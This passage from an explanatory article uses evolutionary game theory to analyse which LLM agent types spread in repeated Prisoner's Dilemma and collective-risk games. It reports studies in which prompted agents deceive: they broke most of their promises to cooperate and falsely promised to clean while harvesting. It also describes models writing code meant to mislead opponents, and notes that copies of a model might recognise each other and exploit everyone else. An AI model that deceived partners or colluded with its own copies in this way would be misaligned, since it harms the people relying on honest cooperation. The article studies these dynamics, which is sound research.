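Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also had the four models play a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Against copies of themselves, the three larger models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) cooperated in every round and so earned 3 points a round. The small Llama-3-8B defected against its copy in nearly every round and earned about 1.

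Those scores don't settle whether Llama-3-8B would spread or die out. If the larger models kept cooperating with a defector, Llama-3-8B would earn 5 a round among them, so its invasion fitness would be 5 − 3 = 2 and it would spread. But the larger models cooperated with it in at most about three of the 50 rounds. Given the distances from mutual defection that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report, Llama-3-8B can't have earned more than about 1.25 a round. Its invasion fitness is therefore about −1.75 or lower, and it dies out. They call its defection contagious, which is true of behaviour within a pair, but the larger models' retaliation also stops the defecting type from gaining users.

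The result also depended on the wording of the task. When the researchers described the game neutrally and relabelled the two actions "Circle" and "Square", the larger models' cooperation in self-play fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. A payoff table therefore applies only to the task description used to build it.

### A table for three types

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* follows the full procedure. All its agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, and differed only in their instructions. The neutral agent's instructions gave it no motive beyond its own payoff. The deceptive agent's instructions let it mislead its opponent when that served its interest. The benevolent agent's instructions were to care equally about both payoffs and not deceive, but to defend its own score against exploitation.

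Each pairing played 15 games of 30 rounds with the payoffs above, and another 15 without messages. In both versions, the software flipped 10% of the agents' actions at random, so an agent could not tell whether a defection was deliberate. The average payoffs per round were:

| Earner | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
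| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The paper does not label this table by condition, but it fits the games in which agents could send messages. The benevolent type is the only one in the table that no other type can invade, and it was also the usual stable type in those games. Without messages, the neutral type was usually the stable one.

Subtracting each column's diagonal entry gives the invasion fitness of every entrant:

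| Entrant | Among neutral residents | Among deceptive residents | Among benevolent residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| Deceptive | −0.64 | – | −0.27 |
| Benevolent | +0.01 | +0.23 | – |

Deceptive agents can't invade either of the other types, and both of those types can invade them. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating in return. Benevolent agents can invade neutral ones by a payoff margin of 0.01, and neutral agents can't invade benevolent ones, so on these averages the benevolent type displaces the neutral type.

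A self-play ranking would have put the neutral type first, with 2.33 against 1.90 for the benevolent type. If the benevolent type took over, every agent would earn less than in a neutral population. "Benevolent" refers only to the agents' instructions. With messages, their play most resembled Hard Tit for Tat, which is slow to forgive, while the neutral agents became more forgiving. When random flips look like betrayals, two unforgiving agents lose many rounds to retaliation.

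### What the error bars add

The lead of 0.01 is tiny compared with the noise. Over the 450 rounds that benevolent agents played against neutral ones, it amounts to 4.5 points. If the neutral agents had defected instead of cooperating in two rounds where their partner cooperated, the benevolent agents would have scored 6 fewer points. The software flipped about 90 actions in those games. Yet the predicted result depends on whether the difference is positive or negative. If the true difference were −0.01, each type would resist the other, and benevolent agents would spread only if their share started above 0.01/(0.01 + 0.06), or 14%.

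The researchers resampled the games 2,000 times, recomputed the table each time, and checked which types were stable. An all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the draws. This percentage measures how well the data support the claim that an established benevolent population resists the other two types. It is more informative than the sign of the 0.01, which doesn't show how easily the result could have been reversed. It is also based on larger differences, the −0.06 and −0.27 in the benevolent column.

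The draws reflect only chance variation in the recorded games, and using another model or rewording an instruction could change the table by more than that. The 70% figure is therefore not the probability that benevolent agents would take over a real market. Without messages, a neutral population was stable in 86% of draws, a deceptive one in 26% and a benevolent one in 21%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because a table can have more than one stable type.

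The 70% also allows a rough estimate of the noise. If an agent's average payoff varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.3 points in every pairing, resampling 15 games would leave the benevolent population stable in about 70% of draws. With the same noise, benevolent entrants in a neutral population would earn more than the residents in only about 54% of draws.

The same estimate shows how many games an analyst would need. The difference between two averages of n games has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an invasion fitness of size s to be two standard errors from zero, each pairing needs about

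n = 8σ²/s²

games. With σ = 0.3, that is 10 games for a difference of 0.27, 200 for 0.06 and 7,200 for 0.01. Fifteen games were enough to show that deceptive agents fail among benevolent ones, but far too few to rank benevolent against neutral.

An analyst who wants a guarantee before seeing any data can use a bound like the one in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), which assumes only that payoffs stay within a known range. For a range c and a table with K entries, every entry is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if each pairing has

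n ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

games. Here c = 5, K = 9 and δ = 0.05. Fixing the sign of a 0.01 difference requires ε = 0.005, and the formula gives about 2.9 million games per pairing.

Such guarantees are usually far too cautious. In a small auction that Wellman and colleagues describe, with 20 simulations per entry, a bound of this kind, improved by using the payoffs' variance, guaranteed only that the entries were within 5.63 of the truth. They then computed the equilibrium of the estimated table and, by resampling, estimated with 95% confidence that a player could gain at most 0.72 by abandoning it. In the true game, the gain was 0.01. But in 100 random auction games, many of the equilibria they found with 100 simulations per entry were spurious, and these steadily disappeared as they ran more simulations, up to 1,000 per entry.

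### A lead over the group is not an invasion test

The deceptive agents did much better in the four-player game, where each agent either harvests apples or cleans up pollution. Harvesters split the apples and cleaners get nothing, but the apples stop growing if too few agents clean. With messages, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 a round, while each groupmate earned 1.38. Without messages, the deceptive agent earned 3.76 and each groupmate earned 2.14. The deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. A cheated partner in the two-player game can retaliate by defecting, but in the four-player game the others can't stop one agent from harvesting, and if they stop cleaning, they lose their own apples too.

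The deceptive agent's invasion fitness depends on how its payoff of 7.13 a round compares with what a benevolent agent earns in an all-benevolent group, because most benevolent agents belong to such groups while deceptive agents are rare. Its lead of 5.75 over its groupmates doesn't measure this. An all-benevolent group would have to earn 28.5 a round in total for each member to match 7.13. The six mixed groups in the study earned between 8.4 and 11.5 with messages, so the deceptive agent can very probably invade. The winner can also depend on whether users compare an agent with its groupmates or with the whole population, as it did in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*.

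An agent can also outscore every opponent and still fail to invade. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o write aggressive and cooperative strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When the two played each other, the aggressive agent averaged 2.09 points a round and the cooperative one 1.55. But two cooperative agents playing each other earned 3.00 each, so the aggressive agent's invasion fitness was 2.09 − 3.00 = −0.91.

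### Studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe complete strategies in words, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into Python programs. They collected 25 programs for each combination of attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral), model and prompt style. One style asked for a strategy directly, another had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and the third presented the game as a practical situation such as trade talks. Each attitude is a type of agent. An aggressive agent, for example, picks one of the 25 aggressive programs at random for each match of 1,000 rounds.

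They then simulated populations of twelve agents. At each step, every agent played every other. One agent was then chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and a copy of it replaced a random agent. This continued until only one attitude was left. In 100 runs with GPT-4o's directly prompted agents, starting with four of each attitude, the aggressive type took over 14% of the time. A type with no advantage or disadvantage would take over 33% of the time.

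The aggressive type still won some runs because the payoff table gives it only a small disadvantage. At the start, an aggressive agent's total is 22.8 and the others' totals are about 27.1, so the next copy is aggressive 30% of the time instead of the 33% expected without selection. In such a small population, selection this weak often leaves the outcome to chance.

With these programs, cooperative agents can't invade an aggressive population either, because they earn 1.55 there while the residents earn 1.81, so this is the threshold pattern. When the researchers started with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind, the aggressive type took over in 66% of runs, close to its starting share of 67%. In that starting population, each aggressive agent plays seven others of its kind, two cooperative agents and two neutral ones, and earns a total of 21.37. A cooperative agent earns 21.38,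 so neither type has an advantage.

Willis and colleagues warn that self-criticism improves aggressive strategies and so makes aggressive populations more likely. The evidence for GPT-4o is mixed. Self-criticism cut the aggressive entrant's disadvantage among cooperative residents from 0.91 to 0.42, but it also let cooperative agents invade an aggressive population, with an advantage of 0.33. In runs that started from the eight-agent majority, aggression won 49% with self-criticism and 66% without it. Random errors helped aggression more consistently. When each action had a 10% chance of being flipped, aggressive takeovers among Claude's self-criticised strategies rose from 16% to 37%, perhaps because opponents could no longer tell whether a defection was deliberate.

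Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the types started in equal numbers and play had no errors, the cooperative type won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type did in the other two. Cooperative and neutral programs often behaved almost identically, so which of them won was largely luck. Aggression's low win rate, at most 27% of runs in any combination, is more informative than the count of ten.

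In all 18 payoff tables without random errors, across both studies, an aggressive entrant earns less among cooperative residents than the residents earn from each other. The deficit ranges from 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with self-criticism to 1.92 for GPT-5.4 Mini with the direct prompt. Aggressive agents were a greater threat when they started as the majority and play included random errors, winning between 52% and 77% of runs. But their win rate exceeded their 67% starting share in only three of the twelve combinations, two with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that later work with hundreds of agents reached a less reassuring result.

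Zúñiga Bolívar ran each simulation 500 times instead of 100, which cut the standard error of a 50% result from 5 percentage points to 2.2. In an earlier analysis with 100 runs, random errors had seemed to make Gemini 3.1 Pro's populations more cooperative, but with 500 runs, the errors reduced cooperative takeovers by 6 points.

Extra runs can't correct errors in the payoff table, however. Each model wrote only 25 programs per attitude and prompt, and another 25 might have earned different payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar makes no claim about other programs the models could have written. To include this uncertainty, an analyst would resample the programs, because playing more rounds between the same two programs doesn't show what else the model might have written.

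In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), the models chose each move themselves and gave a reason for it, producing nearly 32,000 decisions over seven tournaments. Most tournaments had 24 agents, with two copies of each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. After each of five phases, the researchers changed the number of copies of each type in proportion to the square of its relative score.

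The agents knew the probability that a match would end after each round. When it was 75%, most matches lasted a single round, so cooperation had little chance to raise an agent's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and finished with 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and was gone by the third phase. Yet their average scores per move were close, at 2.207 for Gemini and 2.171 for GPT-4o mini. This is probably because GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when it could still meet cooperators, while Gemini's average includes later phases among defectors. A score averaged over a changing population is therefore a poor substitute for a payoff table.

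Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so these outcomes have no error bars. Their rounding rule also hid small differences, since a type with two copies needed a score about 12% above average to gain a third. In the tournament with the newer models and a 25% chance of ending, no type gained or lost a copy in five phases, but that doesn't show that the types were equally fit.

### Choosing each move or writing a program

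When a model writes its strategy as a program, people can inspect the strategy before deployment. Willis and colleagues checked every program by hand for safety, and suggest that users could test a strategy and reject it. Programs take little compute to run, so an analyst can play thousands of matches without calling the model again. Willis and colleagues also used programs because earlier research had found that models choosing move by move missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their last move. Models may already have been getting better at this, since Payne and Alloui-Cros found that their models often identified the strategy they were facing.

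In open-source games, the opponent can read the program too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models understand such code by showing them 239 human-written programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs when the class names were removed, and for 84% when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Getting about one program in eight wrong is a high error rate for a safety check, especially on an easy question about a single opponent that always cooperates.

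The model Kimi K2 then wrote programs with three different aims: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. The agents saw each other's previous programs and rewrote their own over ten rounds of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types were stable once established. In the Coin Game, where players on a grid can gain by taking coins that belong to the other, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. Using the results of one game to predict the winner in the other would therefore have given the wrong answer.

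Inspection is harder when the program's author wants to mislead the reader. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code designed mainly to mislead their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that programs can be formally verified, meaning that their behavior is proved mathematically, but they did not attempt this. A review also covers only the current program, so if an agent can rewrite its strategy after each round, someone has to review every new version.

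The analyst should measure agents in the form in which people will use them. A program keeps the same rules until someone replaces it, whereas a model choosing each move can respond to a message, a new instruction or the opponent's name. Testing a model's live play and testing programs it wrote can give roughly similar results. Gemini 2.5 Flash exploited others readily when it chose its own moves, and its aggressive programs also did unusually well in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations. But a payoff table for a model's programs can't replace one for its live play, because the two are different types by the definition used here.

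### Types missing from the table

Error bars don't account for types the analyst left out. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 points respectively against any opponent. Strategy 4 earns 4 points against strategy 1, 6 against strategy 2, 8 against strategy 3 and 4 against itself.

An analyst who lists only the first three strategies will find that strategy 3 can invade the other two and that neither can invade it. But strategy 4 would invade strategy 3 with an advantage of 8 − 3 = 5, compared with 3 against strategy 1 and 4 against strategy 2. As the analyst adds strategies 2 and 3 to the list, the apparent winner becomes more vulnerable to strategy 4.

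The double oracle method, which Wellman and colleagues describe, is one way to search for missing types. The analyst computes an equilibrium among the listed types, trains a new type to do as well as possible against it, adds that type to the table and repeats. With language models, the analyst could ask a model for instructions or programs that beat the current winner. If a new type does better, the analyst adds it to the table and runs every pairing that includes it. If none does, the current winner has resisted every type this search produced, but a rival company that searches differently may find one that does better.

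## Group size, population size and the chance of takeover

In a large population, an entrant spreads only if it earns more than residents earn among themselves, so outscoring the agents it meets is not enough. If the whole population is one group, however, every resident has the entrant as a groupmate, and the entrant only has to earn more than they do. It can do that by lowering everyone's payoff, including its own, as long as the others lose more.

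Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs for both comparisons, using five commercial AI models, in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026).

### A game for six agents

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player paid. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they didn't pay in. If it falls short, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and all the players lose their remaining money.

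A player who pays x in total keeps 40 − x if the group reaches the target and, on average, (1 − p)(40 − x) if it doesn't. Splitting the target equally costs each player 20 units, or 2 a round, and leaves them 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. For players who care only about their average payoff, splitting the target equally is better than paying nothing when the risk p is above 50%, and the two are equally good at exactly 50%.

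The games used one model from each of five companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Of the 3,950 games, 1,500 mixed two models. They covered all ten pairs, every split of the six seats and risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, with ten games for each combination. Another 550 were self-play games, in which one model filled all six seats, at eleven risk levels. In 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners. The remaining 900 repeated the self-play games with changes such as a reworded prompt or extra questions.

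Most of the models played in nearly fixed patterns. In self-play, 99.7% of Gemini agents paid exactly 2 in every round, even at zero risk, where paying had no benefit. Qwen agents paid 2 for nine rounds, but 95% paid nothing in the last round, so only 2 of Qwen's 110 groups reached the target. Grok agents kept paying long after the pool was full. Claude and GPT agents paid about 20 units at every positive risk, and only GPT paid nothing at zero risk. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

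In separate calls, the researchers asked the models whether an agent gets more on average by paying a fair share and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but they paid the same amounts whatever the risk. This suits an invasion analysis, which assumes that a type's behaviour is fixed. But the models did react to their partners. GPT agents paid only 10.5 units each when Grok filled the other five seats.

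### One Qwen agent among five Gemini agents

At 50% risk, six Gemini agents reach the target exactly and keep 20 units each. If Qwen takes one of the seats and skips its last payment of 2 units, the five Gemini agents pay 100 units in total and Qwen pays 18, so the pool stops at 118, 2 units short of the target. Each Gemini agent then has 20 units left and Qwen has 22, but each agent has a 50% chance of losing what it has left. On average, a Gemini agent keeps 10 units and Qwen keeps 11, which is 10 and 9 units less than each member of the all-Gemini group keeps.

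Qwen sometimes made the last payment, and the average payoffs imply that about four of the ten games reached the target. Over all ten games, Qwen earned an average of 14.40, which is 0.44 more than its groupmates' 13.96 but 5.60 less than Gemini agents earn among themselves.

At any risk below 100%, a member who contributes less than its groupmates has a higher expected payoff than they do, whatever happens to the group. This follows from the rules, which give everyone in a group the same pool and the same lottery.

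The relevant comparison depends on how often residents share a group with the entrant. Suppose a population has N agents, one of them the entrant, and they form random groups of n. A resident has n − 1 groupmates out of N − 1 other agents, so the entrant is one of them with probability

w = (n − 1)/(N − 1)

In this case, Gemini agents earn 13.96 with probability w and 20.00 otherwise:

| Population | Chance that a Gemini agent is grouped with Qwen | Average Gemini payoff | Qwen's advantage |
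|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 13.96 | +0.44 |
| 7 | 83% | 14.97 | −0.57 |
| 8 | 71% | 15.69 | −1.29 |
| 30 | 17% | 18.96 | −4.56 |
| Very large | about 0% | 20.00 | −5.60 |

Adding one agent to the population reverses the sign of the payoff difference between Gemini and Qwen. In a population of seven, each Gemini agent is placed in a group without Qwen one time in six. It earns 20.00 in that group, which raises the Gemini average above Qwen's 14.40. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the definition of evolutionary stability to finite populations and groups of different sizes.

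A generous entrant can have the opposite problem. One Grok agent among five Qwen agents at 50% risk earns 13.40, which is more than the 10.79 that Qwen agents earn among themselves. But Grok's extra payments usually help the group reach the target, so its groupmates earn 19.72. In a population of 30, Grok initially earns 1.07 more than the Qwen agents on average and can spread at first, but in a population of six it initially earns 6.32 less than they do.

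If a company runs six agents on one shared budget and copies whichever has the most left at the end, those six agents are the whole population. The same bias could appear in a large market if users compared their agent only with the agents it had just dealt with. Huynh and colleagues varied the population size, which also changes which agents meet, but they did not test this kind of comparison in a large market.

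### Extortion

The same reversal appears in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the groups are pairs. An extortion strategy guarantees that its user's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple, χ, of its partner's gain. With χ = 3, the user gains three points for every point its partner gains. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* points out that such a strategy should spread in a population of two, because it always outperforms the only other player.

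When two extortioners play each other, both gain nothing. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared extortion with win-stay-lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. They found that win-stay-lose-shift always earns more than extortion when the population is larger than 1 + χ.

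A lone win-stay-lose-shift player among extortioners shows where this limit comes from. If it gains y from each extortioner, then in a population of M it collects (M − 1)y in total, while each extortioner collects χy from it and nothing from the others. It is therefore ahead when M − 1 is greater than χ. With χ = 3, a population of five is enough. In simulations that allowed any strategy based on the previous round, extortion lost its advantage in populations above about ten players.

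Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, also found that common strategies easily outcompete extortion. However, extortioners that can recognise each other can be stable while still exploiting everyone else. This exception could matter for AI agents if copies of a model can identify one another.

### The takeover probability

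The initial advantage describes only the first step. To take over, an entrant's type has to grow from one agent to two, then to three, and so on up to N, and its advantage can change along the way. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived the chance of completing this path under pairwise imitation. For a single entrant of type A among residents of type B, the takeover probability is

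ρ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ Πᵢ exp(−β(f_A(i) − f_B(i))))

where j runs from 1 to N − 1, and i runs from 1 to j.

Here β is the selection strength, and f_A(i) and f_B(i) are the two types' average payoffs over all the groups they might join when there are i agents of type A. The exponential is the chance that the next change in A's numbers is a loss, divided by the chance that it is a gain. It is below 1 when A earns more than B and above 1 when A earns less. The product Π multiplies these ratios from one agent of type A up to j agents, so it grows if A earns less than B over a wide range of i. The sum Σ adds these products for every j, and a larger sum means a smaller chance of takeover.

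If the two types always earn the same, every exponential equals 1, the sum is N − 1, and ρ is 1/N. This is the neutral value, the chance that an entrant takes over by luck alone. For N = 6 it is 0.17, and for N = 30 it is 0.03.

For Qwen entering a population of six at 50% risk, with β = 1 per unit of payoff, the steps are:

| Qwen agents | Qwen payoff | Gemini payoff | Difference | Running product |
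|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.40 | 13.96 | 0.44 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 10.85 | 10.00 | 0.85 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 10.87 | 10.00 | 0.87 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 10.98 | 10.00 | 0.98 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 10.58 | 10.00 | 0.58 | 0.024 |

The products add up to 1.10, so ρ = 1/2.10 = 0.48, nearly three times the neutral value. After a takeover, every agent earns 10.79 instead of 20.00.

In a population of 30, the lone Qwen agent initially earns 4.56 less than the Gemini agents, so the first product is about 95, which alone limits the takeover probability ρ to roughly 1%. Qwen agents keep earning less until there are 14 Qwen agents, and by then the product has passed a trillion. As a result, ρ is about 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion.

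A failed invasion test does not always mean that takeover is unlikely. At 10% risk, missing the target lowers payoffs only slightly, and a lone Qwen agent earns 19.32, while agents in an all-Gemini group earn 19.98. Qwen's invasion fitness is therefore −0.66, but in a population of 30 its takeover probability is 0.12, more than three times the neutral value. This is because the measured payoffs are higher for Qwen agents than for Gemini agents once there are three Qwen agents, and a type often grows from one agent to three by chance.

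An entrant with a real advantage can also fail. If its advantage Δ is the same at every share, the formula simplifies, and k initial copies take over with probability

(1 − e^(−βΔk)) / (1 − e^(−βΔN))

Suppose βΔ = 0.1 in a market of 1,000 users. An agent that starts with one user has a 9.5% chance of taking over. The chance rises to 63% with ten initial users and 99% with fifty. So if an agent dies out after launching with one or two users, that is weak evidence that it was worse than the existing agent.

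### Rare entry and long-run weights

With more than two types, the analyst also needs an assumption about how often newcomers arrive. Huynh and colleagues assumed that newcomers arrive so rarely that each one either takes over or disappears before the next arrives. The population then almost always consists of a single type. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) uses the same assumption because tracking every possible mixture becomes unmanageable as the numbers of agents and types grow. With five types and 30 agents, there are 46,376 possible populations, only five of which consist of a single type.

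A type's long-run weight is the share of time that the population consists of that type. With only Gemini and Qwen in a population of six at 50% risk, Qwen takes over a Gemini population with probability 0.48, and Gemini takes over a Qwen population with probability 0.012. If both kinds of newcomer arrive equally often, Qwen's weight is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.012), or about 98%. With five models, each of the four absent ones is equally likely to be the next newcomer, and the weights come from all twenty takeover probabilities together:

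| Risk | Population | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen | Grok | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 9% |
| 10% | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 6 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 28% |
| 50% | 30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 90% | 6 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 47% |
| 90% | 30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

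The last column shows the average success rate in self-play, weighted by each model's share of time. Picking a model at random would give about 75% at every level of risk, so in the population of six, selection does worse than random choice.

At 90% risk, Gemini has the largest weight in every population from seven agents up to the largest tested, 120. At 50% risk, it leads from eight agents. So even a population of seven or eight can give a different result from a single group. At 10% risk, Qwen leads at every size. Its groups usually miss the target, which isn't worth reaching at that risk, but its agents still pay about 18 units each. They end up with 19.5 units, when they could have expected 36 by paying nothing.

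Gemini has a weight of 1.00 at 50% risk, even though a lone Gemini agent in a population of 30 takes over from Qwen directly with a probability of only 8 in a million. But Claude takes over from Qwen with probability 0.52, and Gemini then takes over from Claude with probability 0.87. An analyst who tested only the direct replacement would miss this route.

The rare-entry assumption is weakest when two types can each grow while rare, as Claude and Qwen can at 50% risk. One of them must eventually take over a finite population, but Traulsen and colleagues warn that this may take arbitrarily long, and Traulsen and Hauert add that the expected time grows exponentially with population size. In a real market, a new model would probably arrive while both were still present. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work in which the rare-entry assumption gave good approximations even when newcomers were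 not extremely rare, but it may not do so for a pair like this one.

### Larger groups

A larger population made selection less harmful in this game at moderate and high risk, but larger groups tend to reduce cooperation. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) varied group size separately from population size in repeated games where players share the benefits of cooperation. Generous strategies, which keep cooperating with a cooperative group and forgive some defection, were the most common in groups of fewer than six, while selfish strategies did better in larger groups.

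Part of the reason is that one defector is harder to punish in a larger group. Suppose a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its groupmates who cooperated in the last round. In a group of four, one defector lowers that probability by a third. In a group of 64, it lowers it by less than 2%, so the defector loses almost none of the others' cooperation.

Hilbe, Wu and colleagues describe each generous strategy by a number s between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning more generous. A lone defector can invade when the group size n exceeds

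(2 − s)/(1 − s)

For s = 0.8, the value in the main simulations, the limit is 6. A strategy with s = 0.9 resists defectors in groups of up to 10, but it has to be less forgiving.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found a similar effect with strategies from language models. Some strategies were selfish and others collective, and agents copied the more successful ones. In groups of 64, selfish strategies dominated in all three games, with poor results for everyone. In groups of four, collective strategies remained common in two of the three games, probably because small groups more often consist entirely of collective agents, and these groups outperform the rest.

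"More agents" can mean a larger population or larger groups. If a platform grows from 600 to 6,000 agents but keeps them in groups of six, residents meet a rare entrant less often, and a type that harms its groupmates is less likely to spread. If the platform instead puts 64 agents in each group, it may weaken the retaliation that kept selfish types out.

### How much the result depends on the set-up

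Each payoff from a mixed group is estimated from ten games. To test whether that was enough, Huynh and colleagues resampled the games 1,000 times and recomputed the weights. The leading model stayed first in at least 93% of the resamples, for both population sizes and all three risks.

The choice of β matters more. At β = 0.1, the same payoffs give Qwen a takeover probability of about 0.3% in a population of 30 Gemini agents, instead of 10⁻¹³. Both are below the neutral 3.3%, so Qwen is at a disadvantage either way, but takeover looks practically impossible only at 10⁻¹³. In the population of six, weak selection also changes which model leads. GPT is narrowly ahead at 50% and 90% risk, and no model has a weight above 0.34. Nobody has measured β for users choosing between these models.

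The outcome also depends on which models are included. Without Qwen, GPT has the largest weight in the population of six at every risk tested. Without Gemini, GPT takes all the weight in the population of 30 at 50% and 90% risk. Qwen's success in small populations and Gemini's in larger ones may therefore not hold for a different set of models or a different game.

The prompt may be the largest source of doubt. All the payoffs used to calculate the weights come from games played under a prompt with two hints at an equal split of 2 units per round. When the researchers removed both hints in self-play, Qwen's average payment rose from about 18 units to 35, and its groups reached the target in all 30 games. They did not repeat the mixed games without the hints. But if Qwen also paid 35 units in groups where Gemini agents paid 20, it would earn less than its groupmates and lose the advantage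 that made it the winner in a population of six.

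## Testing whether two agent types can coexist

The long-run weights in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* depend on the assumption that a newcomer either takes over or disappears. But a newcomer can also stop growing before it takes over, like the hard bargainers that settled at 25% of the second-hand market. Two types can coexist if each passes the invasion test against the other, because either type then starts to recover when its share gets low. Ecologists call this condition mutual invasibility.

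Some pairs that fail the test can still coexist. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) notes that some species need a minimum population before they can grow. Once such a species is common, it may persist next to a rival, but it won't recover if it becomes rare. The same could be true of an agent that is useful only when many people use it.

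### Claude and Qwen in the collective-risk game

In the collective-risk game, groups of six agents risk losing their savings if they pay less than 120 units into a shared pool. At 50% risk, groups that mixed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B earned these average payoffs:

| Qwen agents in the group | Payoff of each Qwen agent | Payoff of each Claude agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18.75 |
| 1 | 20.60 | 18.76 |
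| 2 | 15.85 | 18.55 |
| 3 | 17.70 | 15.50 |
| 4 | 16.23 | 17.50 |
| 5 | 13.82 | 11.80 |
| 6 | 10.79 | – |

Qwen and Claude agents can each invade a group of the other type. A lone Qwen agent among five Claude agents earns 20.60, while agents in an all-Claude group earn 18.75, so Qwen's invasion fitness is +1.85. A lone Claude agent among five Qwen agents earns 11.80, while agents in an all-Qwen group earn 10.79, so Claude's invasion fitness is +1.01.

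Qwen gains because Claude agents contribute about 21 units each when 20 would be enough, which leaves an all-Claude pool about 7 units above the target. A single Qwen agent can contribute a little over 19 units without causing the group to miss the target, and it keeps the difference.

Claude, by contrast, gains because all-Qwen groups almost always miss the target, and one Claude agent's extra payment is sometimes enough to reach it. Judging from the averages, this happened in about three of the ten games. If it had happened in only one, Claude would have earned about 10 and failed the test. The evidence that Claude can invade is therefore much weaker than the evidence that Qwen can.

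The paper doesn't report where the two types balance, so the following figures are new calculations from its payoffs. Suppose Qwen has a share x of a very large population and groups form at random. The chance that m of an agent's five groupmates are Qwen agents is

(5 choose m) xᵐ (1 − x)⁵⁻ᵐ

Weighting the payoffs in the table by these chances gives each type's average payoff. The two averages are equal when Qwen agents make up 10.7% of the population and Claude agents 89.3%. Both types then earn 18.70 on average, almost as much as Claude agents earn without Qwen.

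The formula for two-player games, x* = s(E)/(s(E) + s(R)), would have put the balance at 65% Qwen. It assumes that the entrant's advantage changes linearly with its share of the population, but Qwen's advantage disappears as soon as a group contains two Qwen agents, which average only 15.85. That average is doubtful, because this is the only one of 60 sets of games with Qwen agents in which they earned significantly less than their groupmates, and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* notes that chance could produce one such result in so many tests. If the two Qwen agents had earned 18.55, like their Claude groupmates, the balance would be at 29% Qwen.

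In a population of 30, the two types balance at between three and four Qwen agents. With a selection strength of β = 1, a lone Qwen agent has about an 80% chance of growing into a group of four. But a group this small can easily die out by chance. If each agent compares itself with one other agent per round, three Qwen agents last about 80 rounds on average before the last one switches to Claude.

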